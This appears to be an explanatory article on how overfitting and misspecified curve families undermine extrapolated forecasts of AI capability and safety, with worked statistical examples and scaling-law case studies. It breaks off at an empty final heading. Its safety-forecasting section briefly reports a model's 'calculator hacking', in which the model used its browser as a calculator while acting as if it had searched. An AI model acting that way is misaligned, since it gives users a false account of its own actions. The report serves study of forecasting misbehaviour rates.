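# Overfitting and misspecified model families in held-out tests of AI capability and safety claims

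## Fitted curves, held-out data and the claims they support

A curve can match the data used to make it and still predict new data badly. It may be overfitted, meaning that it fits accidents of the sample, or misspecified, meaning that it was chosen from a family of curves none of which has the right shape. Both problems matter for AI because developers, forecasters and safety researchers often extend patterns from smaller, earlier or more familiar systems or situations to make claims about ones that nobody has yet observed.

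A typical capability claim is that a system trained with ten times the compute (the total amount of arithmetic in training) will score 97% on a certain test. No such system exists yet, so the forecaster fits a curve to the scores of smaller systems and extends it. Published claims can be looser. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the log-perplexity of the company's systems on its own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a system predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the system that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. The post's author, "extrapolating from recent progress", expected further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. The post offers no formula relating log-perplexity to particular capabilities, so the forecast rests on the pattern in past cases.

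The matching safety claim is that a system misbehaves in fewer than one use in some large number. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that no new kind of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would appear in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic, or about one use in 33,000. They took real conversations between users and an earlier system, GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a user's message, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and graded the replies. Their forecast relied on a simple relation, that the rate on new conversations equals the rate on old ones. An audit after release found no new kind of misbehaviour, as they had predicted. But their forecast was far too low for a known kind, "calculator hacking", in which the system uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They forecast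 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between their simulated setting and the live product.

Other safety forecasts do use a fitted curve. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of 100 to 1,000 test queries was to draw out a harmful answer, fitted a line to the ten riskiest, and extended it to deployments of up to 90,000 queries.

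### The vocabulary of curve fitting

This section uses an invented example to explain most of its terms. Suppose five AI systems score 28, 37, 51, 61 and 74 percent on a test, and each was trained with about three times the compute of the one before. The largest used a hundred times the compute of the smallest.

A forecaster who wants to extend the series must first pick a model family, a set of curves that share one formula and differ only in their parameters. Straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bx*, are one such family, with parameters *a* and *b*. (The adjustable numbers inside a neural network are also called parameters, but "weights" is less confusing.) Fitting the family means choosing the parameter values that make the residuals, the gaps between observed and predicted scores, as small as possible overall. Part of each residual is noise, which is variation unrelated to compute, such as the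 effect of the random numbers that start a training run.

The forecaster fits the curve's parameters to the training data and uses validation data to choose between families or settings. The forecaster uses test data only once, after every choice, to measure the error of the result. Only test data are held-out data in the strict sense. In-sample error is error on the data used in fitting, and out-of-sample error is error on any other data. These terms all refer to the curve. An AI system has its own training data, usually text, but the whole system is a single point on the forecaster's chart.

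In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted several families of curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of capability. It then compared how well each family predicted data left out of the fit. Those data serve as validation data because they are used to choose the family.

Interpolation is prediction inside the range of the fitted data, and extrapolation is prediction outside it, whether in scale, time or kind of situation. In the example, forecasting a system midway between the second and third is interpolation, and forecasting one with ten times the compute of the fifth is extrapolation.

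A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a system's error or score to its size, training data or compute. Developers fit it to small, cheap runs and use it to predict results at scales they cannot afford to try (Bryant and Liu, 2026, *Practical Scaling Laws*).

A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, at which a fitted curve gives the system a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The best-known figures are in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on more than a hundred software tasks.

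Charts of both quantities usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of about 1,440, or between ten and eleven doublings. Steady doubling makes a straight line on such a chart, but the scale also makes long extrapolations look short, because a small extension of the line may represent a tenfold increase.

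### How overfitting differs from misspecification

With compute on a logarithmic scale, the best straight line for the same five systems passes within two points of every score and reaches 97% at ten times the largest system's compute. But if the true relation is an S-shaped curve that levels off towards 100%, and each measured score differs from it by about one point of noise, the true score at that compute is 88%.

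A forecaster might instead try quartic curves, which have five parameters. One of them passes exactly through all five scores, and its forecast for the same system is 217%.

The table compares the two families, first fitted to the five systems, then fitted to an unlimited number of systems within the same hundredfold range of compute.

| Family and target | Forecast from five systems | Forecast from unlimited systems, same range | True score |
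|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 10 times the compute | 97% | 98% | 88% |
| Quartic, 10 times the compute | 217% | 85% | 88% |
| Straight line, 100 times the compute | 120% | 121% | 95% |
| Quartic, 100 times the compute | 856% | 74% | 95% |

The quartic's absurd forecasts from five systems come from overfitting. The curve is flexible enough to bend to fit one point of noise per system, and those bends grow outside the range of the data. More data of the same kind fix this because the noise averages out. The straight line's error comes from misspecification, which more data don't fix. No straight line levels off, so even the best one keeps rising past 100%. The quartic is misspecified too, which becomes clear once the overfitting is gone. It forecasts well at ten times the compute, then bends downwards, because a quartic can't level off either.

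A simpler family therefore reduces overfitting but may worsen misspecification. The line is much the safer choice with five systems, and the worse of the two at both distances with unlimited data. The forecaster cannot tell from the five scores alone that an S-shaped family would have been better than either.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) summarizes classical learning theory as the study of how large a sample must be before the fitted predictor comes close to the best one in its class. More data reduce that gap, but not the gap between the best predictor in the class and the truth. Error bars can leave out this second gap, so a forecast can have a narrow band around it and still be wrong by several times the band's width. A common way to compute error bars is to refit the curve to many random resamples of the data and report the spread of the forecasts. Bryant and Liu warn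 that this spread shrinks as data points accumulate but excludes any systematic offset caused by a misspecified formula.

Misspecification also occurs in formulas that researchers use every day. The standard scaling law for language models, known as Chinchilla after a 2022 system, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *L* is the loss (the system's prediction error), *N* the number of weights, *D* the amount of training data, and the other five symbols are the parameters of the curve. For a fixed amount of data, the loss in this formula always falls as the system grows. Real networks with too many weights for their data begin to memorise it, and their loss on new data can rise. No choice of the five parameters makes the curve turn upwards, so Bryant and Liu added a term that does.

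### Why a random split tests only interpolation

The usual check on a fitted curve is to set aside a random portion of the data, fit the curve to the rest, and measure its error on the held-out points. This works well for catching overfitting but poorly for catching misspecification that shows only outside the range of the data, because almost every held-out point has fitted points on either side of it. In the example, if any one of the three middle systems is held out, a line fitted to the other four misses its score by at most 2.3 points. At ten times the compute, a linear fit misses by about nine points.

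Bryant and Liu ran this comparison on real data, applying the Chinchilla formula to language-model training runs published by Porian and colleagues. Their random test was five-fold cross-validation, which divides the runs at random into five parts and holds out each in turn. They also held out roughly the tenth of runs with the most compute and, separately, the runs with the most data. The typical error in predicted loss was about 6% both in-sample and under the random split, but it rose to about 10% on the runs with the most compute and 12% on those with the most data. From the first two figures alone, a researcher would have correctly concluded that the formula was not overfitting, but would have learned little about how well it predicts loss on larger runs.

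An extrapolation test does not always give a larger error than a random split. On another published set, in which some systems were trained on the same text many times, the same formula was off by about 23% under the random split and by only about 10% on the highest-compute runs, presumably because the runs it fits worst are elsewhere in the set. Neither test can replace the other, because they measure different things.

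The type of split can change which formula looks best. Bryant and Liu trained small systems on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Under the random split, their own formula had the lowest error, and a rival called Farseer had more than three times as much. But on the highest-compute runs, Farseer beat their formula in 86% of paired resamples. Someone who used random cross-validation to choose a formula for predicting larger runs would have picked the worse of the two.

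The same problem arises with data collected over time. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) uses second-by-second records from a Canadian Coast Guard ship. Under a random split, nearly every test record had neighbours in time in the training data. Across ten repeats of the split, the test error barely changed, and training and test scores stayed close for every type of predictor. Training on earlier records and testing on later ones sharply widened the gap between the two scores for predictors built from many decision trees. Repeating a random split can show that its result is stable, but not that the result will hold for later data.

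A claim about larger systems therefore needs a test set of larger systems, and a claim about later systems needs one from later dates. But later data may otherwise resemble the earlier data. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) found that after its records were split by date, 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans appeared on both sides. A trend in AI scores has the same weakness if the later systems come from the same few developers and face the same test questions.

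A claim that has passed every test of size and date can still fail on different kinds of task. METR (2026) reported that time horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its mostly software-based tasks, partly because the systems perceived screens poorly. Holding out a random tenth of the software tasks, or the longest tenth, would not have revealed that gap.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate their safety forecast from hundreds of queries to tens of thousands, and they tested it against larger sets of queries. But they assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same source, and they generated both in the same way. If real users ask for harmful things in ways that the generator never produced, a larger batch from the same generator will not reveal the difference.

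## Why a curve that fits early data can be wrong about later data

Noise and misspecification can each cause an error that is too small to notice within the range of the data but large beyond it. In a few simple cases, algebra gives the size of each error exactly.

### How noise in the fit grows with distance

Suppose a forecaster has ten measurements, one at each whole number from *x* = 1 to *x* = 10, and wants to forecast the value at *x* = 20. Each measurement is the true value plus noise, whose typical size is its standard deviation, σ. The forecaster fits a straight line by least squares, choosing the line that minimizes the sum of squared residuals.

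Ten new measurements at the same places would have different noise and so would give a slightly different line. The standard error of the forecast is the typical amount by which it would vary from one such repeat to the next. For a straight line, the standard error at the point *x*₀ is

σ√(1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)²/*S*ₓₓ),

where *n* is the number of measurements, *x̄* is the average of their *x*-values, and *S*ₓₓ is the sum of the squared distances of the *x*-values from that average. The first term comes from uncertainty about the line's height. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further the line runs from the middle of the data. Here *n* is 10, *x̄* is 5.5 and *S*ₓₓ is 82.5, so the standard error at *x* = 20 is σ√(0.1 + 210.25/82.5), or 1.63σ. In the middle of the data it is 0.32σ.

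Penn State's online statistics course shows the same widening in real data, using a line that relates skin cancer death rates to latitude in 49 US states. The 95% confidence interval for the average death rate is 11 deaths per 10 million people wide at 40 degrees, close to the states' average latitude of 39.5, and 29.9 wide at 28 degrees.

A forecaster who suspects that the true relation bends would naturally add a term in *x*², which turns the line into a quadratic with three parameters. The table gives the standard error of the fitted value for the line, the quadratic and a cubic, all fitted to the same ten points.

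| Family | Parameters | At *x* = 5.5 | At *x* = 10 | At *x* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.32σ | 0.59σ | 1.63σ |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.48σ | 0.79σ | 8.94σ |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.48σ | 0.91σ | 51.8σ |

The third parameter increases the standard error only a little within the range of the data, but at *x* = 20 it makes the standard error five and a half times as large. To bring the quadratic's standard error at that point down to the line's 1.63σ, the forecaster would need about 30 measurements at every *x*-value instead of one.

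The extra parameter lets the quadratic follow a bend. Suppose σ is 1 and the true curve is 0.05*x*², which reaches 20 at *x* = 20. The best straight line for *x* = 1 to 10 stays within 0.6 of this curve at all ten points, so noise largely hides the bend. At *x* = 20 the line gives 9.9, which is 10.1 too low, and noise brings its typical miss to 10.2. The quadratic has no such systematic error, but noise alone gives it a typical miss of about 8.9.

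If the bend were half as large, the line would predict much better than the quadratic, with a typical miss of 5.3 against the same 8.9, even though the line would still be the wrong shape. The two families predict equally well when the coefficient of *x*² is about 0.044. A standard significance test at the 5% level on these ten points would detect a bend of that size only about one time in seven. The choice between families therefore changes the forecast greatly, but the early data give little basis for making it.

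Scaling-law forecasts spread out in the same way. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted one formula to independent samples of small training runs. The curves agreed near the data but separated at larger scales, mostly because their estimates of the floor differed so much. Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that uncertainty about a scaling law's exponent widens the forecast's range with each tenfold increase in scale beyond the pilot runs.

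### Curves that agree early and separate later

The standard-error formula assumes that the forecaster has the right family. Often two families with very different futures look almost the same at first. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in every period, for ever. A logistic curve, the commonest S-shape, starts in the same way and then levels off:

*y* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

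Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate, and *t*₀ is the turning point, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and its growth starts to slow in absolute terms. Long before *t*₀, the curve is almost exactly the exponential *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). The exponential is larger than the logistic by a factor of 1 + e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)), which stays close to 1 until *t* nears *t*₀. The table shows both curves for a ceiling of 100, *k* = 1 and *t*₀ = 6.

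| Time | Logistic | Exponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 1.002 |
| 3 | 4.74 | 4.98 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 26.9 | 36.8 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 8 | 88.1 | 739 | 8.39 |

At time 3 the gap is 5%. At time 8 it is more than eightfold.

In practice the early gap is even harder to see, because the forecaster adjusts the exponential to fit the data. For example, the best exponential fitted on a logarithmic scale to noise-free readings from the logistic curve at times 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a growth rate of 0.985 instead of 1. It is within 1% of all four readings, but its forecast for time 8 is 658, about seven and a half times the true value.

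Even if we know the curve is logistic, we may still predict later data wrongly. A logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 and a turning point at 8.3 has the same early growth as the one in the table. At time 3 the two differ by less than 5%, but one levels off ten times higher than the other. If the readings aren't precise enough to tell the two curves apart, we can't use them to determine the ceiling or the turning point.

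Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this problem in the first weeks of Covid-19 in Spain. They started from the standard SIR model, which tracks how people move from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead. They added a class of confined people, whom lockdown protects from infection. People enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*. The outcome depends on *R*₀*p*/(*q* + *p*), where *R*₀ is the average number of people each infected person would infect without confinement. If this quantity is below 1, infections peak and decline, but if it is above 1, lockdown slows the epidemic for a while and then exponential growth resumes at a lower rate. Growth in cases slows at first in both situations, so a slowdown does not show that a peak is coming.

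Castro and colleagues fitted these equations to Spain's daily count of active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The curve fit past data closely, but the 95% range of forecasts ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. They estimated a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Infections peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which changed the process that the curve described. The peak therefore doesn't show that 26% was a bad estimate. Even three weeks after the peak, the forecast date for cases to fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

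Poor data were not the main cause of the wide range of forecasts. Castro and colleagues also generated perfect case counts from their own equations, choosing parameters under which the epidemic escapes control, and fitted the same equations to the growing phase. Even with the correct model family and error-free data, the forecasts varied widely, and 3% of them showed an epidemic under control. In principle, perfect data from a known formula determine its parameters exactly. But the fitting method has to allow for some noise, because real counts can't be assumed to be perfect, and when growth is exponential, even a little noise leads to very different forecasts. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

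*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports a similar pattern for Zika in Brazil, where estimates of the epidemic's final size settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. The paper suggests using knowledge from outside the case counts to address this. Mosquitoes become scarce in Brazil from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. Fixing it early in the fit made the estimates of final size converge.

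When an AI forecast predicts a percentage score on a test, the forecaster knows in advance that the ceiling cannot be above 100. AI time horizons have no such limit, so a forecaster who fits an S-shaped curve to them has to estimate the ceiling from the data or from an argument about what will stop the growth.

### Why intervals can shrink around a wrong answer

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) gives the standard account of why more data don't fix misspecification. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. With bell-shaped noise of constant size, it gives the same curve as least squares. If the model family contains the true process, the estimates approach the true parameter values as data accumulate. White, building on earlier work by Huber and others, described what the estimates approach when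 the family doesn't contain the true process.

They approach the member of the family that is closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If *g* is the true distribution of the data and *f* is a member of the family, the divergence is

*D*(*g*‖*f*) = ∫ *g*(*x*) log[*g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*)] d*x*.

For each possible observation, the logarithm compares its probability under *g* and *f*. The integral averages this comparison over the observations that the true process produces. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the divergence between two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ as *d*²/(2σ²), where *d* is the difference between their averages.

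The lecture notes also explain why White's result holds. Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that maximise the average of log *f* over the data. As data accumulate, that average approaches the average of log *g* minus the divergence *D*(*g*‖*f*). Only the divergence depends on the parameters, so the fit can only make the divergence small. If no member of the family matches the truth, the divergence never reaches zero, however much data the forecaster collects.

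When a straight line is fitted to data from the earlier curve, 0.05*x*², more data narrows the forecast interval around the wrong value. For data spread evenly over *x* = 1 to 10, the closest line is 0.55*x* − 1.1, which gives 9.9 at *x* = 20, where the true value is 20. With ten measurements and a known noise level of 1, the 95% interval for the value at *x* = 20 runs on average from 6.7 to 13.1. With 1,000 measurements it runs from 9.6 to 10.2, and with 100,000 from 9.87 to 9.93.

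White also showed that the usual formula for the width of such intervals fails under misspecification, and he gave a replacement, now called the sandwich estimator. In *Models as Approximations, Part I* (2014), Buja, Berk and colleagues compared the two formulas on data about homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts and found that the sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the usual ones. The share of industrial buildings in a tract had a clear statistical link to homelessness under the usual formula, but the link was no longer convincing under the sandwich formula. A sandwich interval still describes uncertainty about the closest line, however, so in the example it would narrow around 9.9 as data were added.

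Which fitted curve is closest to the true one also depends on where the data lie. With bell-shaped noise of constant size, the divergence is proportional to the squared gap between the two curves, averaged over the *x*-values in the data, so values of *x* that never occur have no effect. For *x* = 11 to 20, the closest line to the same curve is 1.55*x* − 11.6, which is nearly three times as steep as the early line and gives 19.4 at *x* = 20. The line that best fits the early data therefore fits the later data poorly. A forecaster who fits one line to early AI systems and another to later ones may see a sudden acceleration even though a single smooth curve produced both sets of data.

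*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the same problem with an imagined study of pay. Suppose the same curve relates income to education for men and women, but the men and women in an industry have different levels of education. Straight lines fitted separately to the two groups will have different slopes. An analyst may then conclude that education affects income differently for men and women, when only their levels of education differ.

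Statisticians call a change in the distribution of inputs covariate shift. A common remedy, which *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces to Shimodaira (2000), is to fit the curve with more weight on the early points that resemble the later ones. This requires some early points in the range being forecast. If the largest system so far has a tenth of the compute of the one in the forecast, there are no such points to weight.

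No such remedy is necessary when the model family is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of such problems, plain maximum likelihood on the early data predicts the later data as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, even though none of the data come from the later region. Distance still increases the error, which also depends on how much information the early data contain about the parameters that matter later. For the straight line and ten points above, the theorem's measure of error equals 2.65, the square of the 1.63 in the standard-error formula.

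A correctly specified model family would therefore solve most of the problem, but a forecaster can rarely count on having one. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, a review of White's later book on the subject, Shalizi grants that some statistician may once have written down a completely correct family, but thinks it would be stupid to assume that this is common.

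### Why accurate neural networks are not a counterexample

Large neural networks seem to break the rule that flexible model families overfit. Many have more weights than training examples and can match every example exactly, noise included, yet still predict new examples well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls this benign overfitting. It distinguishes this from tempered overfitting, where the fitted noise clearly harms the predictions but leaves them roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, where the network matches all its training data and is wrong everywhere else.

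Catastrophic overfitting occurs at the peak of a pattern called double descent. As a network grows, its error on new data rises until the network is just large enough to match every training example, then falls as it grows further. The quartic that forecast a score of 217% for an AI system was at this peak, with five parameters for five scores. It arguably failed because it was flexible enough to match the data but not flexible enough to do so smoothly.

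Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains that more flexibility can be harmless if the fitting method prefers simple curves among those that match the data. One example is a polynomial with powers up to *x*¹⁵⁰ and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power, so the fit uses high powers only when they are needed to match the data. This polynomial describes both simple and complicated data reasonably well, although it can also match pure noise. In another comparison, a penalised polynomial with powers up to 15 did at least as well as a plain quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same order, on all three problems and for every amount of data that Wilson tried.

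The number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting. The quadratic in the first table had a standard error of 8.94σ because the fit left its third parameter free. A quadratic with a penalty that halves the estimated bend still has three parameters, but its standard error is 4.69σ. If the true curve is 0.05*x*² and σ is 1, halving the bend causes a systematic error of about 5, and the typical total error is 6.9, which is smaller than for either the line or the free quadratic.

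But most of the evidence that flexible networks predict well concerns new data like the training data. One of the guarantees that Wilson relies on makes this explicit. With probability at least 1 − δ,

*R*(*h*) ≤ *R̂*(*h*) + Δ√((log(1/*P*(*h*)) + log(1/δ))/2*n*).

Here *h* is the fitted predictor, *R*(*h*) is its expected error on new examples from the same source as the training data, *R̂*(*h*) is its average error on *n* independent training examples, Δ is the range of possible errors, and *P*(*h*) is the weight assigned to *h* before anyone saw the data, with simpler predictors given more weight. A predictor that matches the data and was simple enough to have a high weight must therefore have a low *R*(*h*). The bound does not apply to examples from any other source.

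Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, tested how networks of ReLU units predict outside the range of their training data. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so the whole network consists of straight pieces joined together. Just outside the training range, the networks' predictions became almost perfectly straight lines along any direction away from the origin. The networks therefore failed there on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions that they had learned well inside the range. Such a network can fit curves where it has data, but beyond the data it acts much like the straight line in the earlier examples.

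More training data of the same kind mostly improve the fit inside the range they cover. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small ReLU networks, each with at most twelve bends, on points from the curve *x*². Going from 5 points to 150 cut the error about eightfold, mainly because the networks put their bends in better places. Past its last bend, each network still continued the curve as a straight line.

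Rocha and colleagues conclude from results like these that a system generalises outside its training data only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that produced the data. That condition is plausible for exact answers at any distance from the data, but it is too strict for useful forecasts, because errors take some distance to grow. For example, the straight line that misses 0.05*x*² by 10.1 at *x* = 20 misses it by only 1.1 at *x* = 11, which is about the size of the noise.

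The experiments also show that neural networks can extrapolate well when their built-in form matches the task, which is the neural-network version of correct specification. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate straight-line relations well if the training examples surround the origin in every direction, and poorly if some directions are missing. Networks built from S-shaped tanh units extrapolated the tanh function when the training range was wide enough. Graph neural networks, which process sets of linked items, could find shortest paths in larger graphs than any they had trained on if their design included the right non-linear step.

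The theory has also not been shown to apply to the systems people most want to forecast. Xu and colleagues' proof covers extremely wide ReLU networks with two layers, though their experiments found the same behaviour at other depths and widths. Rocha and colleagues saw similar divergence with a smoother unit called GELU, but warn that the ReLU theorem does not automatically extend to such units. Neither set of experiments tests a large language model. These models have such broad training data that it can be hard to tell whether a new task lies outside them. High accuracy on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on unfamiliar ones, but it is not evidence that the system will fail.

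A forecaster fitting a curve to AI progress has less to go on than a neural network, which may learn from millions of examples whose range includes the new case. The forecaster often has data on a few dozen systems at most, all smaller or earlier than the one in question, and so has to assume the curve's shape beyond them.

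## Predicting training loss from smaller systems

Forecasters have better evidence about the curve for training loss than about most other measures of AI progress, because they can train small systems of whatever sizes they choose and measure how the loss changes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², about 14%. A system that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary has a loss of ln 32,000, about 10.4.

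### What a fit can determine

The Chinchilla formula from the first section divides loss into three parts:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the irreducible loss, or floor, that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the extra loss from having only *N* weights, and the third is the extra loss from having only *D* tokens of training data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. With α = 0.34, ten times as many weights cut the second term by 54%.

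In a fit, *E*, *A* and α can compensate for one another. The table leaves out the data term and compares the published estimates for Chinchilla with invented values that give a lower floor and a slower decline.

| Weights | *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406, α = 0.34 | *E* = 1.61, *A* = 148, α = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.464 | 2.462 |
| 1 billion | 2.044 | 2.057 |
| 10 billion | 1.852 | 1.845 |
| 1 trillion | 1.724 | 1.675 |

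From 100 million to 10 billion weights, the two curves differ by less than 1%, so a little noise would hide the difference. But the first curve reaches a loss of 1.70 at about 36 trillion weights, and the second reaches it at about 0.3 trillion.

*A* is also hard to estimate because it equals the second term for a system with a single weight, far smaller than any real system, so a small change in α requires a large change in *A*. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to networks that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, and got a range of 0.14 to 0.29 for α. Across that range, *A* has to rise from 0.5 to 5.4 to keep the second term the same at 6.6 million weights, a typical size in their data. They could not determine the floor either. Values from 0 to about 0.2 fit almost equally well, although the true floor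 must be above zero.

The estimated floor also depends on the formula. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) added one parameter to the Chinchilla formula and refitted it to the same language-model runs, and the floor fell from 0.45 to 0.03. None of their runs were large enough for the loss to level off, so they do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. A fitted floor may therefore be a poor estimate of the lowest loss that any system could reach.

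### How two teams reached different advice

A developer with a fixed amount of compute, *C*, must choose between a larger system and more data. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so doubling *N* means halving *D*. Under this constraint, the loss predicted by the Chinchilla formula is lowest when size is proportional to *C*^(β/(α+β)) and the amount of data is proportional to *C*^(α/(α+β)).

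*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that most extra compute should go into model size. Its results implied that a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 5.5 times as many weights and 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, had 175 billion weights but was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

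Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should increase each about 3.2 times. Developers turned this into a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took about as much compute to train as the earlier Gopher and had a quarter as many weights, but it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

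Later work traced the disagreement mainly to how Kaplan's team had measured small systems. Pearce and Song (2024) pointed to how the team counted weights. It had left out the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers that the network can process. These layers hold a much larger share of the weights in a small network than in a large one. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) identified three other causes: how the team counted the last layer's compute, a warm-up period at the start of training that was too long for small systems, and optimiser settings that should have changed with scale. Correcting for these brought their results close to Hoffmann's advice.

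Lourie and colleagues found that the method of counting a system's weights matters less than the training settings. They counted the weights of one set of small systems in six ways, and each count gave a reasonable scaling law. But they could hardly see a scaling law without a thorough search for good training settings.

Hoffmann's own analysis contained a different error. The team estimated the best size in three ways. The first two gave an exponent of about 0.5, while the third, which fitted the formula above to all the runs at once, gave 0.46 with an interval only 0.001 wide. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a published chart and repeated the third method. They found that the published curve did not fit the reconstructed data well, and that such a narrow interval would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the team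 had probably made fewer than 500. Their refit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and β from 0.28 to 0.37, which moved the exponent to 0.51, in line with the other two methods.

Hoffmann's team later explained that the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best curve. If it also stopped early on each resample of the data, that would explain why the resampled estimates barely differed. The model family contained a better curve than the published one, so the problem was neither overfitting nor misspecification. A plot of the residuals would have revealed the error without any held-out data.

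### Rigid and flexible formulas

All these corrections left the Chinchilla formula in place. Videau and colleagues argue that the formula itself is wrong. Because it adds a size term to a data term, it implies that extra data reduce the loss by the same amount however large the system is. They estimated this effect directly from published runs and found that extra data helped larger systems more. Their own formula allows for this with one more parameter, *k*:

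*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*.

With *k* = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. On the two main sets of runs, the best value of *k* was between 0.31 and 0.45.

An extra parameter almost always reduces in-sample error, whether or not it is useful. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, therefore argued that researchers should judge scaling laws by their error at scales larger than those used to fit them.

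In the same year, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed a much more flexible family in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. A pure power law is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic scales. A broken power law joins several straight pieces with smooth bends. With one bend, or break, it is

*y* = *a* + *bx*^(−*c*₀) (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*),

where *d* is the position of the break, *f* sets how gradual it is, and *c*₁ is the change in slope. Each further break adds three parameters. Such a curve can stall, speed up or reverse direction.

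That flexibility does not help if the formula has the wrong inputs. Bryant and Liu fitted a broken power law with two breaks to the original Chinchilla runs. Its typical error was 6.4% in-sample and 6.7% on the runs with the most compute, compared with 1.8% and 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. The second break made almost no difference. As is usual, they had combined size, data and compute into a single value before fitting. Two runs with the same combined value can have different losses, but the formula predicts the same loss for both, however many breaks it has.

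Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended broken power laws to several inputs at once in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*. They compared four versions, which can all approximate the same curves given enough breaks. The versions differ in which features of the loss curve they build in, such as how the loss approaches its floor and how overfitting makes it rise again. On one set of language-model runs, the simplest version missed the held-out points by about 2.0% and the full version by about 0.8%. The full version also extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. As with the penalised polynomials in the previous section, which shapes a family favours can matter more than how many it can produce.

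Even when a model family has the right shape, fitting it cannot predict a break too far beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues showed this with small networks that learn to tell whether the number of 1s in four particular positions of a 40-digit binary string is odd or even. The loss barely moves for the first few hundred training steps and then falls. They generated noise-free data from their formula for this task and refitted the formula to the early part. The fit predicted the later fall only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the break.

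### Tests on larger runs

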